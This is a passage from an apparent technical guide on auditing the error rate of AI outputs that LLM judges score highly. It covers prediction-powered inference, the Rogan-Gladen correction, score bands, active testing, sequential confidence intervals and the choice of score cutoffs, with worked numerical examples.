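The gain from judge scores can be small even over the full range of scores. In Lyu and Thompson's study, the best judge explained 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings after recalibration, which limits the possible reduction in standard error to about 4.3%. In their simulations with partly labeled data, the best version of PPI had a standard error between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of the workers' labels alone. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the unexplained variation may be disagreement among workers rather than mistakes by the judge.

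To gain more, the auditor needs a prediction that still varies within the tail. The second judge described earlier rejects 150 of the 1,000 outputs, including 60 of the 99 wrong ones. Counting a rejection as a prediction of 1 and an acceptance as 0 gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Source of prediction | *λ* = 1 | Best *λ* | Score or verdict bands instead |
|---|---|---|---|
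| First judge's scores | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.65 |
| Second judge's verdicts | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

The original PPI does badly with the second judge because most of that judge's rejections are false alarms. The best weight is about 0.35, the difference between the error rates of the outputs the judge rejects (40%) and accepts (5%). For a yes-or-no prediction, the best weight gives the same precision as sampling from the accepted and rejected outputs in proportion to their numbers. Bands work better for the first judge's scores because the error rate rises slowly and then steeply, while a single weight can only fit a straight line.

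### A limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat PPI with the best weight. They also prove that *r*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right. In that case, a judge can at most double the effective number of gold labels, however many outputs it scores.

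A judge that meets this condition is a weak guide to the verdicts. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge with 90% agreement does no better by this measure than a person who calls every answer right. The most useful judge of this kind would catch all 10 errors in every 100 answers and wrongly reject 10 correct ones. Its *r*² is 0.44, so 100 labels combined with its scores would give an estimate as precise as 180 labels alone. That figure approaches 200 as errors become rarer.

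Dorner and colleagues show that an unbiased judge can have any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100% and still save no labels. For example, if a judge rejected a random 10% of the same model's answers, it would agree with the experts 82% of the time and get the overall error rate exactly right, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with theirs, so they would save no labels.

The running example meets the condition for the limit because the second judge agrees with the gold labels on 871 of the 1,000 outputs, fewer than the 901 that are right. The actual gain is far below the limit, with 100 labels worth about 122.

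A better judge has a higher limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could make each label as informative as up to four labels without the judge. Gains above twofold are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized checker.

The researchers also measured the best possible gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B. It was often much lower, especially on MMLU. When Llama 3.1-405B gave probabilities instead, the factor was higher for every model it judged and slightly above two for Llama 3-70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

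### Correction after banding

Score bands and PPI draw on the same information, so using both adds little. Fisch and colleagues combine them by applying PPI within each band, with a separate weight *λ*ₕ:

estimate = sum over bands of (*N*ₕ/*N*) × [*e*ₕ + *λ*ₕ × (average *g*ᵢ over the band − average *g*ᵢ over its labeled outputs)]

The variance formula for score bands still applies if the auditor replaces *e*ₕ × (1 − *e*ₕ) with the variance of *z*ᵢ − *λ*ₕ × *g*ᵢ in the band.

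Liu and colleagues measured how much this correction could improve the estimate in their simulated audits. They calculated the best weight for each band from the complete set of labels, which a real auditor would not have. With ten score bands, those weights reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, because scores within a band were too similar to explain much of the remaining variation.

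A real auditor has to estimate the weights, which can add more error than the correction removes. When the researchers fitted one weight for all the bands in a group, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 3.1% reduction to a 1.0% increase. Fitting a separate weight for each band increased the error by 2.7% to 8.6% on the human-preference datasets. Without score bands, the same kind of correction had reduced the error by 5% to 38%. These tests used labels for a quarter of each pool, usually far more than 100 labels, so fitting the weights would be even harder in a small audit.

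Correction is therefore most useful to an auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample and can no longer set quotas by score band. It can also help when the prediction uses information besides the score band, such as a second judge's verdict.

A fitted correction also makes it easy to underestimate the uncertainty. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into an expensive judge's ratings. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true average in only 15% to 52% of runs, depending on the amount of data. Coverage rose to 93% to 99% when they measured the curve's errors on ratings not used to fit it and refitted the curve in every bootstrap sample. Even with both changes, a sample without errors gives a weight of zero and an interval with no width.

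### Correcting the acceptance rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction, described earlier for reviewers' mistakes, offers another way to use a judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts a share *s* of right outputs and *f* of wrong ones, then

share of outputs that are right = (acceptance rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Lee and colleagues recommend this method for reporting a model's accuracy. They estimate the sensitivity *s* and the specificity 1 − *f* from outputs with gold labels.

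The result describes everything the judge scored, on both sides of the cutoff. It is not the tail error rate, and the auditor can't obtain that by applying the formula within the tail, where the acceptance rate is 100% by definition. Combining the formula with Bayes' rule gives

tail error rate = *f* × (*s* − *P*) / [*P* × (*s* − *f*)]

where *P* is the acceptance rate over all outputs. When few wrong outputs pass, the answer is almost proportional to *f*, which is hard to measure precisely. For the judge in the first worked example, which accepts 90% of right outputs, 10% of wrong ones and half of all outputs, the tail error rate is 10%. With 100 labels drawn from everything the judge scored, about 50 would be wrong outputs, and the estimate of *f* would have a standard error of 4.2 points. The resulting standard error for the tail error rate is 4.8 points. Spending the 100 labels in the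 tail itself gives 3.0 points and needs neither *s* nor *f*.

#### Why weak judges make it unstable

The denominator *s* − *f*, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the judge separates right outputs from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. The table assumes that half of all outputs are right. It also assumes that the auditor has unlimited judge verdicts and 100 labels, split evenly between right and wrong outputs.

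| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | *J* | Standard error for the share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.8 points |
| 93% | 51% | 0.42 | 9.4 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | about 50 points |
| Gold labels alone | | | 5.0 points |

The second row uses the average rates Iyengar found for eight judges on competition mathematics. With a judge that has these rates, the auditor would do better to ignore its verdicts and report the share of correct outputs in the sample.

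Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats gold labels alone. If a judge is equally reliable on right and wrong outputs, it must be correct at least 85% of the time to help. At 90%, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of outputs are right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

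Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same two rates to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into a rejection rate. If a judge rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, a 10% failure rate corresponds to an 18% rejection rate. They then make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Every practical method they compared, including versions of PPI, was less likely to approve a good model than a hypothetical test that uses the judge's exact rates. They call this difference the oracle gap.

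With 10,000 outputs scored by this judge and a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points if the auditor knew the judge's rates, but 3.8 points if the auditor had to estimate them from 100 random labels. Using those labels alone would give a standard error of 3.0 points. Scoring more outputs with the judge would hardly reduce the 3.8-point error.

An auditor can reduce the instability by ruling out implausible values of *s* and *f*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two rates together, but keeps the judge's rates within 75% intervals calculated from the gold labels. This adds some bias but reduces variation. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods without bands. A version with bands based on the judge's confidence reduced it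 by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were few. An auditor who needs a guaranteed upper limit should avoid the method, because the bias could make the limit too low.

### Why old error rates don't carry over

An auditor can reuse old measurements of a judge's mistakes instead of buying new labels, but only if certain quantities have not changed. PPI requires the judge's average mistake to be the same, and the Rogan-Gladen correction requires *s* and *f* to be the same. A third method, which looks up the old error rate at each score, requires those error rates to be the same.

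Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the new outputs differ from the old labeled ones only in the share that are right. In their simulation, half the new outputs were right, while the share among the old ones varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan found the same advantage with human preferences between chatbot answers. When they changed the share of wins in the labeled data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the estimate from their fitted curve was off by 14 points and the Rogan-Gladen estimate by less than 1. When the shares matched, their curve had less than a third of the Rogan-Gladen estimate's error.

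Selecting outputs by score changes *s* and *f*. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, and a system generates 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 16 are wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. So on prompts the system can't solve, the judge accepts 81% of the selected answers, although its rate for individual answers is still 10%. An auditor who applied the 10% rate to the selected answers would greatly overestimate their quality.

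Training against the judge can have the same effect, as in Zhou's experiment, where the share of wrong answers accepted (*f*) rose from 65% to 91%. Suppose 20% of answers are right both before and after training, and the judge always accepts them. The acceptance rate would then rise from 72% to 93%. Using the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old *f* of 65% would give an estimate of 79% right answers after training, instead of 20%.

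A second judge's rejection rates can also change in the tail, because the wrong outputs there are ones that the first judge mistakenly scored highly. In the running example, the second judge rejects 61% of the tail's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If it had rejected 80% of wrong outputs in an earlier test on ordinary outputs, using 80% instead of 61% would give a tail error rate of 7.1% instead of 9.9%.

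### Sharing labels between models

Reusing a judge's error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
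|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI with a tuned weight, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

When the same rates were used for both models, the correction increased the error in the raw estimate, and its intervals still excluded zero. The judges separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Mistral Large, for example, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI's estimate had the right sign but overstated the difference.

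Fiedler's recommended check, that *J* is reasonably high for each model and similar between them, is necessary but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero. But the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals again excluded zero. PPI with separate labels gave differences of less than 1 point.

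PPI has the same problem when it uses another model's labels. If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, a 1-point difference in accuracy changes the acceptance rate by only *J* points. To convert acceptance rates back into accuracy, *λ* must therefore be 1/*J*, which turns PPI into the Rogan-Gladen correction. With gold labels for the model's own outputs, the auditor can choose a small *λ* when the judge is poor, so that the estimate relies mainly on those labels.

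Reusing labels for a different judge is much safer. A gold label applies to an output regardless of which judge scores it, so the auditor can run a new judge on the labeled outputs and measure its mistakes without paying experts again. If the new judge also defines a new tail, only labeled outputs above its cutoff count towards the tail error rate, and the auditor still needs to know their inclusion probabilities.

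### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking an old calibration with fresh labels before relying on it. They fit a curve that predicts trusted ratings from judge scores, using outputs from one system. For each new system, they collect a small sample of trusted ratings and calculate the average difference between these and the curve's predictions. If that average differs significantly from zero, they refit the curve or decline to report an absolute score.

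They tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. GPT-5 supplied the trusted ratings, so the experiment measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people. They fitted the curve on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test for a second run of that model, for the same model with a different prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system they had told to give confusing, low-quality answers, overrating those answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

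The test also detected a judge's bias toward its own outputs. When GPT-4o-mini judged code that it had written, the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh labels for each system. They warn that a calibration can be correct on average and still be wrong at the extremes, because overrated and underrated outputs can cancel out. The fresh labels used to estimate the error rate among the highest-scored outputs should therefore come from those outputs.

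### Checking old labels on a fresh sample

An auditor can adapt the test to the running example as follows:

1. Before buying new labels, use the old ones to predict the error rate in each band, and choose the largest average mistake that would be acceptable.
2. Draw a fresh random sample from every band of the current tail, and have experts label it under the same definition of "wrong".
3. Subtract the predicted rate from the fresh error rate in each band, multiply by the band's share of the pool, and add up the results.
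4. Calculate a 95% interval for this average mistake, using the variance formula for score bands.
5. Treat the old rates as confirmed only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable range.

Suppose labels from an earlier model gave error rates of 3%, 6%, 12% and 30% in bands A to D. Applied to the current pool, those rates give a predicted error rate of 6.6%. The auditor buys 100 fresh labels, with quotas of 47, 29, 14 and 10 for the four bands, and the experts find 2, 2, 3 and 5 errors. The fresh estimate is 9.9%, which is 3.3 points above the prediction, with an interval for the difference from −1.9 to 8.5 points.

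The old rates would pass an ordinary significance test because the interval includes zero, even though the true error rate is 1.5 times the prediction. The fifth step avoids this mistake. If the auditor had set a limit of 3 points, the old rates would fail.

Checking whether the old error rates still hold takes as many labels as estimating the tail error rate from scratch. With proportional quotas, the auditor would need about 250 fresh labels to measure the average mistake in the old rates to within 3 points, and those labels would measure the tail error rate itself equally precisely. A smaller sample can reveal a gross failure, such as the one with the deliberately unhelpful system, but 50 labels leave a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

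The auditor should therefore report the fresh estimate whether or not the old rates pass the test. Switching to the old 6.6% after a pass would bring back any bias the test missed, and an interval calculated from the old labels wouldn't account for that bias.

Old labels can still improve the fresh estimate. If there are several hundred, the auditor can use them to fit the combined error predictor described earlier for forming bands, then use its predictions in place of *g*ᵢ in PPI. The auditor can also use the old labels to set *λ* instead of estimating it from a handful of new errors. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the verdicts in the new tail, 100 fresh labels give the same precision as 133 used alone. If the model or the judge has changed too much, the estimate may be less precise than one from the fresh labels alone, but it remains unbiased.

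## Labelling in rounds and stopping early

An auditor may be able to have the experts label the 100 outputs in rounds instead of all at once. The first round may show where the errors are, so the auditor can use the remaining labels where they help most. If the answer is clear after 50 labels, the auditor can skip the other 50. But the earlier estimates and intervals assume that the experts' verdicts don't affect which outputs get labelled or how many, and either step breaks that assumption.

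### Learning the quotas from a pilot

A pilot is a small first batch of gold labels that counts toward the budget. Liu and colleagues use a fifth of the budget for the pilot, or two labels per band if that is more, and divide these labels among the bands in proportion to band size. They then use the pilot verdicts to estimate the variation within each band, set quotas for the remaining labels accordingly, and draw the second batch at random from the unlabeled outputs.

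A small pilot gives poor estimates of variation. In the running example, a pilot of 20 labels would have about 9, 6, 3 and 2 in bands A to D. There is a 69% chance that the nine outputs from band A are all correct, and a 49% chance that the two from band D get the same verdict. In 97% of pilots, at least one band shows no variation, and Neyman allocation would then give that band no more labels. Liu and colleagues guard against this by taking the square root of each estimated spread, which makes the quotas less extreme, and by returning to proportional quotas if any band shows no variation. For one combination of dataset and judge, every simulated pilot triggered this fallback.

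Pooling the two batches within each band gives a biased estimate of the error rate if the pilot's verdicts determined the size of the second batch. Suppose 20% of a large band is wrong and the pilot takes five outputs from it. The auditor labels five more if the pilot finds no errors, and 20 more if it finds any. The pilot finds no errors 33% of the time, and it then makes up half of the band's sample, compared with a fifth when it finds errors. As a result, the pooled error rate averages 18.0% instead of 20%.

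An unbiased alternative, which Liu and colleagues call completion, uses the second batch alone to estimate the error rate among the outputs left over from the pilot:

band estimate = (pilot errors + outputs left after the pilot × error rate in second batch) / *N*ₕ

This wastes most of the information in the pilot, because each pilot label represents only its own output. With *P* pilot labels, a total of *n* labels and proportional quotas in both rounds, it multiplies the variance of a single proportional sample by

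(1 − *P*/*N*) / (1 − *P*/*n*)

In the running example, that is an increase of 22%, whereas perfect quotas would reduce the variance by only 11%. A third method, the composite, averages the pilot's error rate and the completion estimate with weights fixed in advance. It is also unbiased and matches pooling exactly if the second round follows the proportional plan.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on their 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels per system, including 50 for the pilot. With learned quotas, pooling had a smaller mean squared error than a single proportional sample for 14 systems. The composite did for one system, and completion for none. Pooling did best despite a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points.

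Setting the second-round quotas from the judge's confidence alone gave a smaller error for all 19 systems than using quotas learned from the pilot's verdicts. The auditor can calculate these score-only quotas before collecting any labels, so they don't require rounds. Averaging the two kinds of quotas did improve the estimates. The table compares the rules when the auditor pools all the labels.

| Second-round quotas | Systems with smaller error than score-only | Median change in mean squared error | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
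|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | – | – | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | +9.6% | 75.2% to 91.2% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | +1.6% | 92.2% to 94.0% |
| Half learned, half score-only | 17 of 19 | −7.4% | 88.1% to 93.5% |

The last rule did less well on human preferences, where it beat score-only quotas in only one of eight settings, by 1.4%. Its intervals also contained the true value less often than they should have.

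Bias explains only part of this undercoverage. The composite's estimate and its variance estimate are both unbiased, but with the original learned quotas its 95% intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The median variance estimate was between 55% and 75% of the true variance, while a few very large ones kept the average correct. When the researchers substituted the true variance, coverage rose to 94% or 95%. For pooled estimates, they also had to remove the bias to reach that level. An auditor can't make either correction in practice, so the ordinary interval formulas are unsafe after a pilot has set the quotas.

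### Choosing one output at a time

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) goes further and chooses each output using all the earlier verdicts. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts how likely each unlabeled output is to be wrong. The computer draws one output at random, favoring those more likely to be wrong, and an expert labels it. The surrogate can then learn from the verdict before the next draw.

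The levelled unbiased risk estimator corrects for the extra suspicious outputs with a weight for each label:

estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over labels of *v*ₘ × *z*ₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *n*) / (*N* − *m*)] × {1 / [(*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*ₘ] − 1}

Here *z*ₘ is 1 if the *m*th labeled output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *q*ₘ is the probability with which the computer selected it from the *N* − *m* + 1 outputs still available. If all of those outputs were equally likely to be selected, the weight is 1. On the last of 100 draws from a pool of 1,000, an output that was twice as likely to be selected as it would be under equal probabilities gets a weight of 0.5, and one that was half as likely gets a weight of 2. On the first draw, the corresponding weights are 0.55 and 1.90. The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided every unlabeled output could have been drawn.

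If the auditor could sample outputs in proportion to the actual errors, every labeled output would be an error and the weighted estimate would be exact. In practice, a surrogate model predicts where the errors are, and any sampled error that it rated unlikely gets a large weight.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced computation by giving the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and never updating it. On text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, their estimates had a median error 32% lower than those from random sampling. The method performed poorly for one Llama 2 model on a movie-review dataset, which they traced to a large number of wrong gold labels. A wrong gold label can make an output that looked safe count as an error, and that error gets a huge weight because the output had a low selection probability.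 Their bootstrap method for judging the accuracy of a single run produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value 88% of the time.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine these weights with the PPI correction:

estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over labels of *v*ₘ × [*z*ₘ − *λ* × (*g*ₘ − average *g* over the pool)]

where *g* is a cheap prediction of *z*. The sampling probabilities change too, because the auditor now needs labels where the prediction is likely to be wrong. In 1,000 trials on each of several datasets, with up to 500 labels, this usually had a lower median error than either random sampling or ordinary active testing. On the two image datasets, ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The combined method did better there, although with *λ* = 1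 it only matched random sampling on one of them.

These experiments measured numerical losses on tables and images, not the yes-or-no errors that a judge misses. In the running example, a surrogate would also have little to learn from, because 100 labels contain about ten errors.

Adapting the sampling between batches helps more when the important cases are extremely rare. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, evaluated programs that find records of the same product, paper or restaurant in two databases, where sometimes only one pair in 3,000 was a match. A random sample of 2,000 pairs would contain hardly any matches, so it would give a poor estimate of the share of matches the program finds. Their method labels pairs in batches. After each batch, it updates the estimated chance of a match in each score range, recalculates the best sampling probabilities and draws the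 next batch. Like the weighted designs described earlier, it uses sampling weights and a minimum selection probability.

After 2,000 labels, this method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six of seven datasets. On one set of product records, random sampling and proportional bands had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored likely matches. But fixed weights did about as well as updated ones when the original scores were accurate, and random sampling was competitive when matches were less rare. Marchant and Rubinstein also note that random sampling is adequate for estimating overall accuracy. A tail error rate near 10% is the same kind of quantity, so an auditor shouldn't expect gains this large over random sampling.

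### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose an auditor draws outputs with equal probability but recalculates a 95% interval after every few labels, planning to stop when it looks conclusive. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true error rate, but the chance that at least one of them misses is higher. The following figures use the normal approximation, with equally spaced looks at a sample from a large pool:

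| Number of looks | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Exact limits have the same problem. Suppose an auditor starts with the 59-label plan for ruling out a 5% error rate, extends the sample to 93 labels (allowing one error) if it fails, and then to 124 (allowing two) if it fails again. A pool with a 5% error rate would wrongly pass 7.5% of the time within two attempts and 9.3% within three.

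The harm from stopping early depends on the reason for stopping. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, simulated audits of wildlife records from Kenya, whose species labels determine a biodiversity score. They checked a Bayesian 95.5% interval for the score after 100 labels and after every 25 more, and stopped once it was narrow enough. With random sampling, the final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 audits, but in only 53 audits did all the intervals along the way contain it. Stopping on width therefore did little harm here, but an auditor who waited for a result they liked could have stopped at an interval that missed the true score.

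### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to decide when to stop a hand check of election ballots. The check ends when the lower limit on the winner's share of the vote passes one half. The auditor can look at the interval after every ballot and stop for any reason, and the 95% chance still holds.

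The method works like a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that 10% of the outputs in a large pool are wrong. The auditor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next output is right, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Under that claim, right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a winning bet earns a ninth of the stake. An auditor who always stakes half their money gains 5.6% when the output is right and loses 50% when it is wrong.

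If the claim is true, the auditor's average wealth stays at $1 under any betting strategy. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, because otherwise an auditor who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average. This bound is called Ville's inequality. An auditor who reaches $20 can reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how many times they have checked the results.

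An auditor who stakes half the money each time reaches $20 after 56 labels if all of those outputs are right. Reaching $20 takes 70 labels with one error, 84 with two, 97 with three and 111 with four, provided the errors don't all come at the end. Staking everything would require only 29 right outputs, the same as a fixed sample, but a single error would lose all the money. Staking half gives the fastest long-run growth if the true error rate is 5%.

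In a finite pool, the fair odds change with each label. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use a formula that, for bets on right outputs, becomes

*c*ᵢ = (claimed number of wrong outputs − errors found so far) / (*N* − *i* + 1)

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ*ᵢ × (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)]

Here *c*ᵢ is the chance that the next output is wrong if the claim is true. The auditor sets the bet size *λ*ᵢ before seeing the verdict and keeps it small enough that wealth can't become negative. In the example above, *λ* is 0.56.

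A computer runs this betting game against every possible error rate at once, and the rates it hasn't rejected form the interval. A two-sided 95% interval requires a second set of bets, on outputs being wrong, and a threshold of $40 for each direction.

Being able to stop early makes the interval wider. After 10 errors in 100 labels, the half-stake game rules out error rates above 18.9%, whereas the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a planned sample of 100 is 16.4%. Even with the best constant stake, the game would need about 177 labels with the same share of errors to reach a limit of 16.4%.

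### Audits that use these sequences

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the betting method to company accounts. The auditor wants to know what share of the total reported value is misstated, so a mistake in a large transaction counts for more. At each step, the auditor draws one of the remaining transactions with probability proportional to its reported value, checks it and updates the confidence interval for the misstated share. The audit stops once the interval is narrow enough. In simulations, this took fewer checks than equal-probability sampling, especially when a few transactions held most of the value. An auditor of AI outputs could use the same design to weight each error by the number of people who saw it.

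An AI system's predictions can speed up the audit in two ways. The auditor can sample items in proportion to their value times their predicted misstatement, which works well if the predictions are known to be close to the truth. Otherwise, an unexpected misstatement could get an enormous weight, and the auditor has to keep the bets small to allow for it. The auditor can also use the predictions only to correct the result, as PPI does, with a weight learned from earlier verdicts. Shekhar and colleagues recommend this when the quality of the predictions is unknown. In their simulations, the saving was large when the predictions closely tracked the misstatements and shrank as the correlation fell.

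Lin and colleagues adapt this approach to checking labels in a method called ATLAS. It sorts records into groups, predicts each group's error rate from past verdicts, and usually chooses the next record from a large group with uncertain labels. Each verdict gives a new estimate for the whole dataset:

new estimate = predicted overall rate + [*M*ᵍ / (*N* × *π*ᵍ)] × (*z* − predicted rate in group)

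where *M*ᵍ is the number of unchecked records in the chosen group and *π*ᵍ is the probability of choosing that group. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, and the betting method turns the series of estimates into a confidence sequence. The table shows the median number of labels needed to estimate an error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Wildlife records | CIFAR-10N images | ReImageNet images | CleanCoNLL text |
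|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random sampling | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions as correction | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions guide sampling | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Normal interval, fixed sample | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |
| Serfling's inequality, fixed sample | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |

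On the wildlife records and CIFAR-10N, ATLAS needed about half as many labels as a fixed random sample with a normal interval. This was partly because it stopped early and partly because it used group information that the fixed sample ignored, so a fixed sample with well-chosen bands might have narrowed the gap. On the other two datasets, ATLAS needed roughly twice as many labels as the normal interval, although that interval is only approximate and the calculation assumed the auditor knew the true variance. Serfling's inequality, which guarantees coverage for a fixed sample, needed far more labels than ATLAS on every dataset.

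The method with the lowest median on CleanCoNLL failed to reach the target within 5,000 labels in about a quarter of the runs. All of these audits needed more than 100 labels, so they don't show that ATLAS would work well with a budget of about 100.

### When a single fixed sample is better

For a small audit, the choice between a fixed plan and the half-stake betting game depends mainly on how far the true error rate is from the limit. Suppose the auditor can buy up to 100 labels from a large pool and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. The fixed plan allows at most four errors in 100 labels. The betting game ends when the bankroll reaches $20 or after 100 labels.

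| True error rate | Fixed sample succeeds | Betting game succeeds | Average labels used in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 65 |
| 2% | 95% | 88% | 74 |
| 5% | 44% | 31% | 93 |

If the true error rate is 1%, early stopping saves about a third of the labels and rarely changes the result. At 5%, it saves only seven labels on average and is considerably less likely to show that the rate is below 10%. At 9.9%, the rate in the running example, neither method is likely to show this.

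An audit that stops as soon as its results look good also gives a misleading point estimate. In the betting game, every audit that succeeds within 100 labels has an observed error rate of at most 3.1% (three errors in 97 labels), even if the true rate is 5%. The auditor should therefore report the upper limit and the stopping rule, and not present the sample's error rate as an unbiased estimate.

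An auditor following a fixed plan can still stop early in one case, when the audit has already failed. If the plan permits four errors in 100 labels, the auditor can stop at the fifth error without increasing the risk of a false pass. In the running example, this would happen after about 50 labels on average, saving half the budget. The error rate among those labels would overestimate the true rate on average, because the audit always stops on an error.

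If the experts work in two batches anyway, the auditor can plan to check the results once after each batch, using 97.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. The chance that either interval misses the true error rate is then at most about 5%, provided each has its stated coverage. The intervals are about 14% wider, which takes about 31% more labels to offset. Allowing for a check after every label would take even more labels.

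With 100 labels and no strong reason to expect a clear answer early, a single banded sample with quotas fixed in advance is the better choice. It also lets several experts work at the same time, whereas choosing outputs one by one makes each expert wait for the previous verdict. A confidence sequence gives a wider interval, but it is the better choice when each label takes hours of expert time and the error rate is probably far below the acceptable limit, or when the auditor can't commit to a sample size in advance.

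## Choosing a score cutoff and guaranteeing the error rate above it

So far, the auditor has used a cutoff fixed before the labels arrived. Many developers instead start with a limit on the error rate, such as 5%, and want the lowest cutoff that meets it, because a lower cutoff keeps more outputs. The auditor then needs the labels both to find a cutoff and to show that the error rate above it is within the limit.

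### Why the best-looking cutoff disappoints

If you choose a score cutoff because few of the labeled outputs above it are wrong, the error rate you observe above it will be too low as an estimate, because the search favors cutoffs where the sample happened to contain few errors.

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong at every score, so no cutoff is better than any other. The auditor labels 100 random outputs from a large pool and looks at the 20 with the highest scores, then the top 40, 60, 80 and 100. There is a 45% chance that at least one of these groups has an observed error rate of 5% or less. If the auditor looked only at the full 100, the chance would be 6%. Most of these misleadingly low rates come from the top 20, where the observed rate is 5% or less whenever there is at most one error.

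Kang and colleagues set a target of at least 90% precision, which means an error rate of at most 10%, and chose the cutoff that met it on a random labeled sample of real data. Over 100 runs per dataset, this method missed the target up to 75% of the time. On one dataset, more than half the runs had error rates above 35%.

### Fresh labels or a divided allowance

The simplest remedy is to use separate labels for choosing the cutoff and checking it. After choosing a cutoff by any method, the auditor labels a new random sample of the outputs above it and calculates an exact upper limit on the error rate from those labels alone. The limit is valid even if the cutoff was chosen poorly, because the new labels weren't used to choose it.

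When the auditor has few labels, the check takes up many of them. With 100 labels, the auditor could use 41 to choose the cutoff and 59 to check it. As explained earlier, the auditor can then conclude that the error rate is below 5% only if none of those 59 outputs is wrong. A cutoff with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. If the cutoff fails, the auditor can't test another on the same labels at the full 5% risk.

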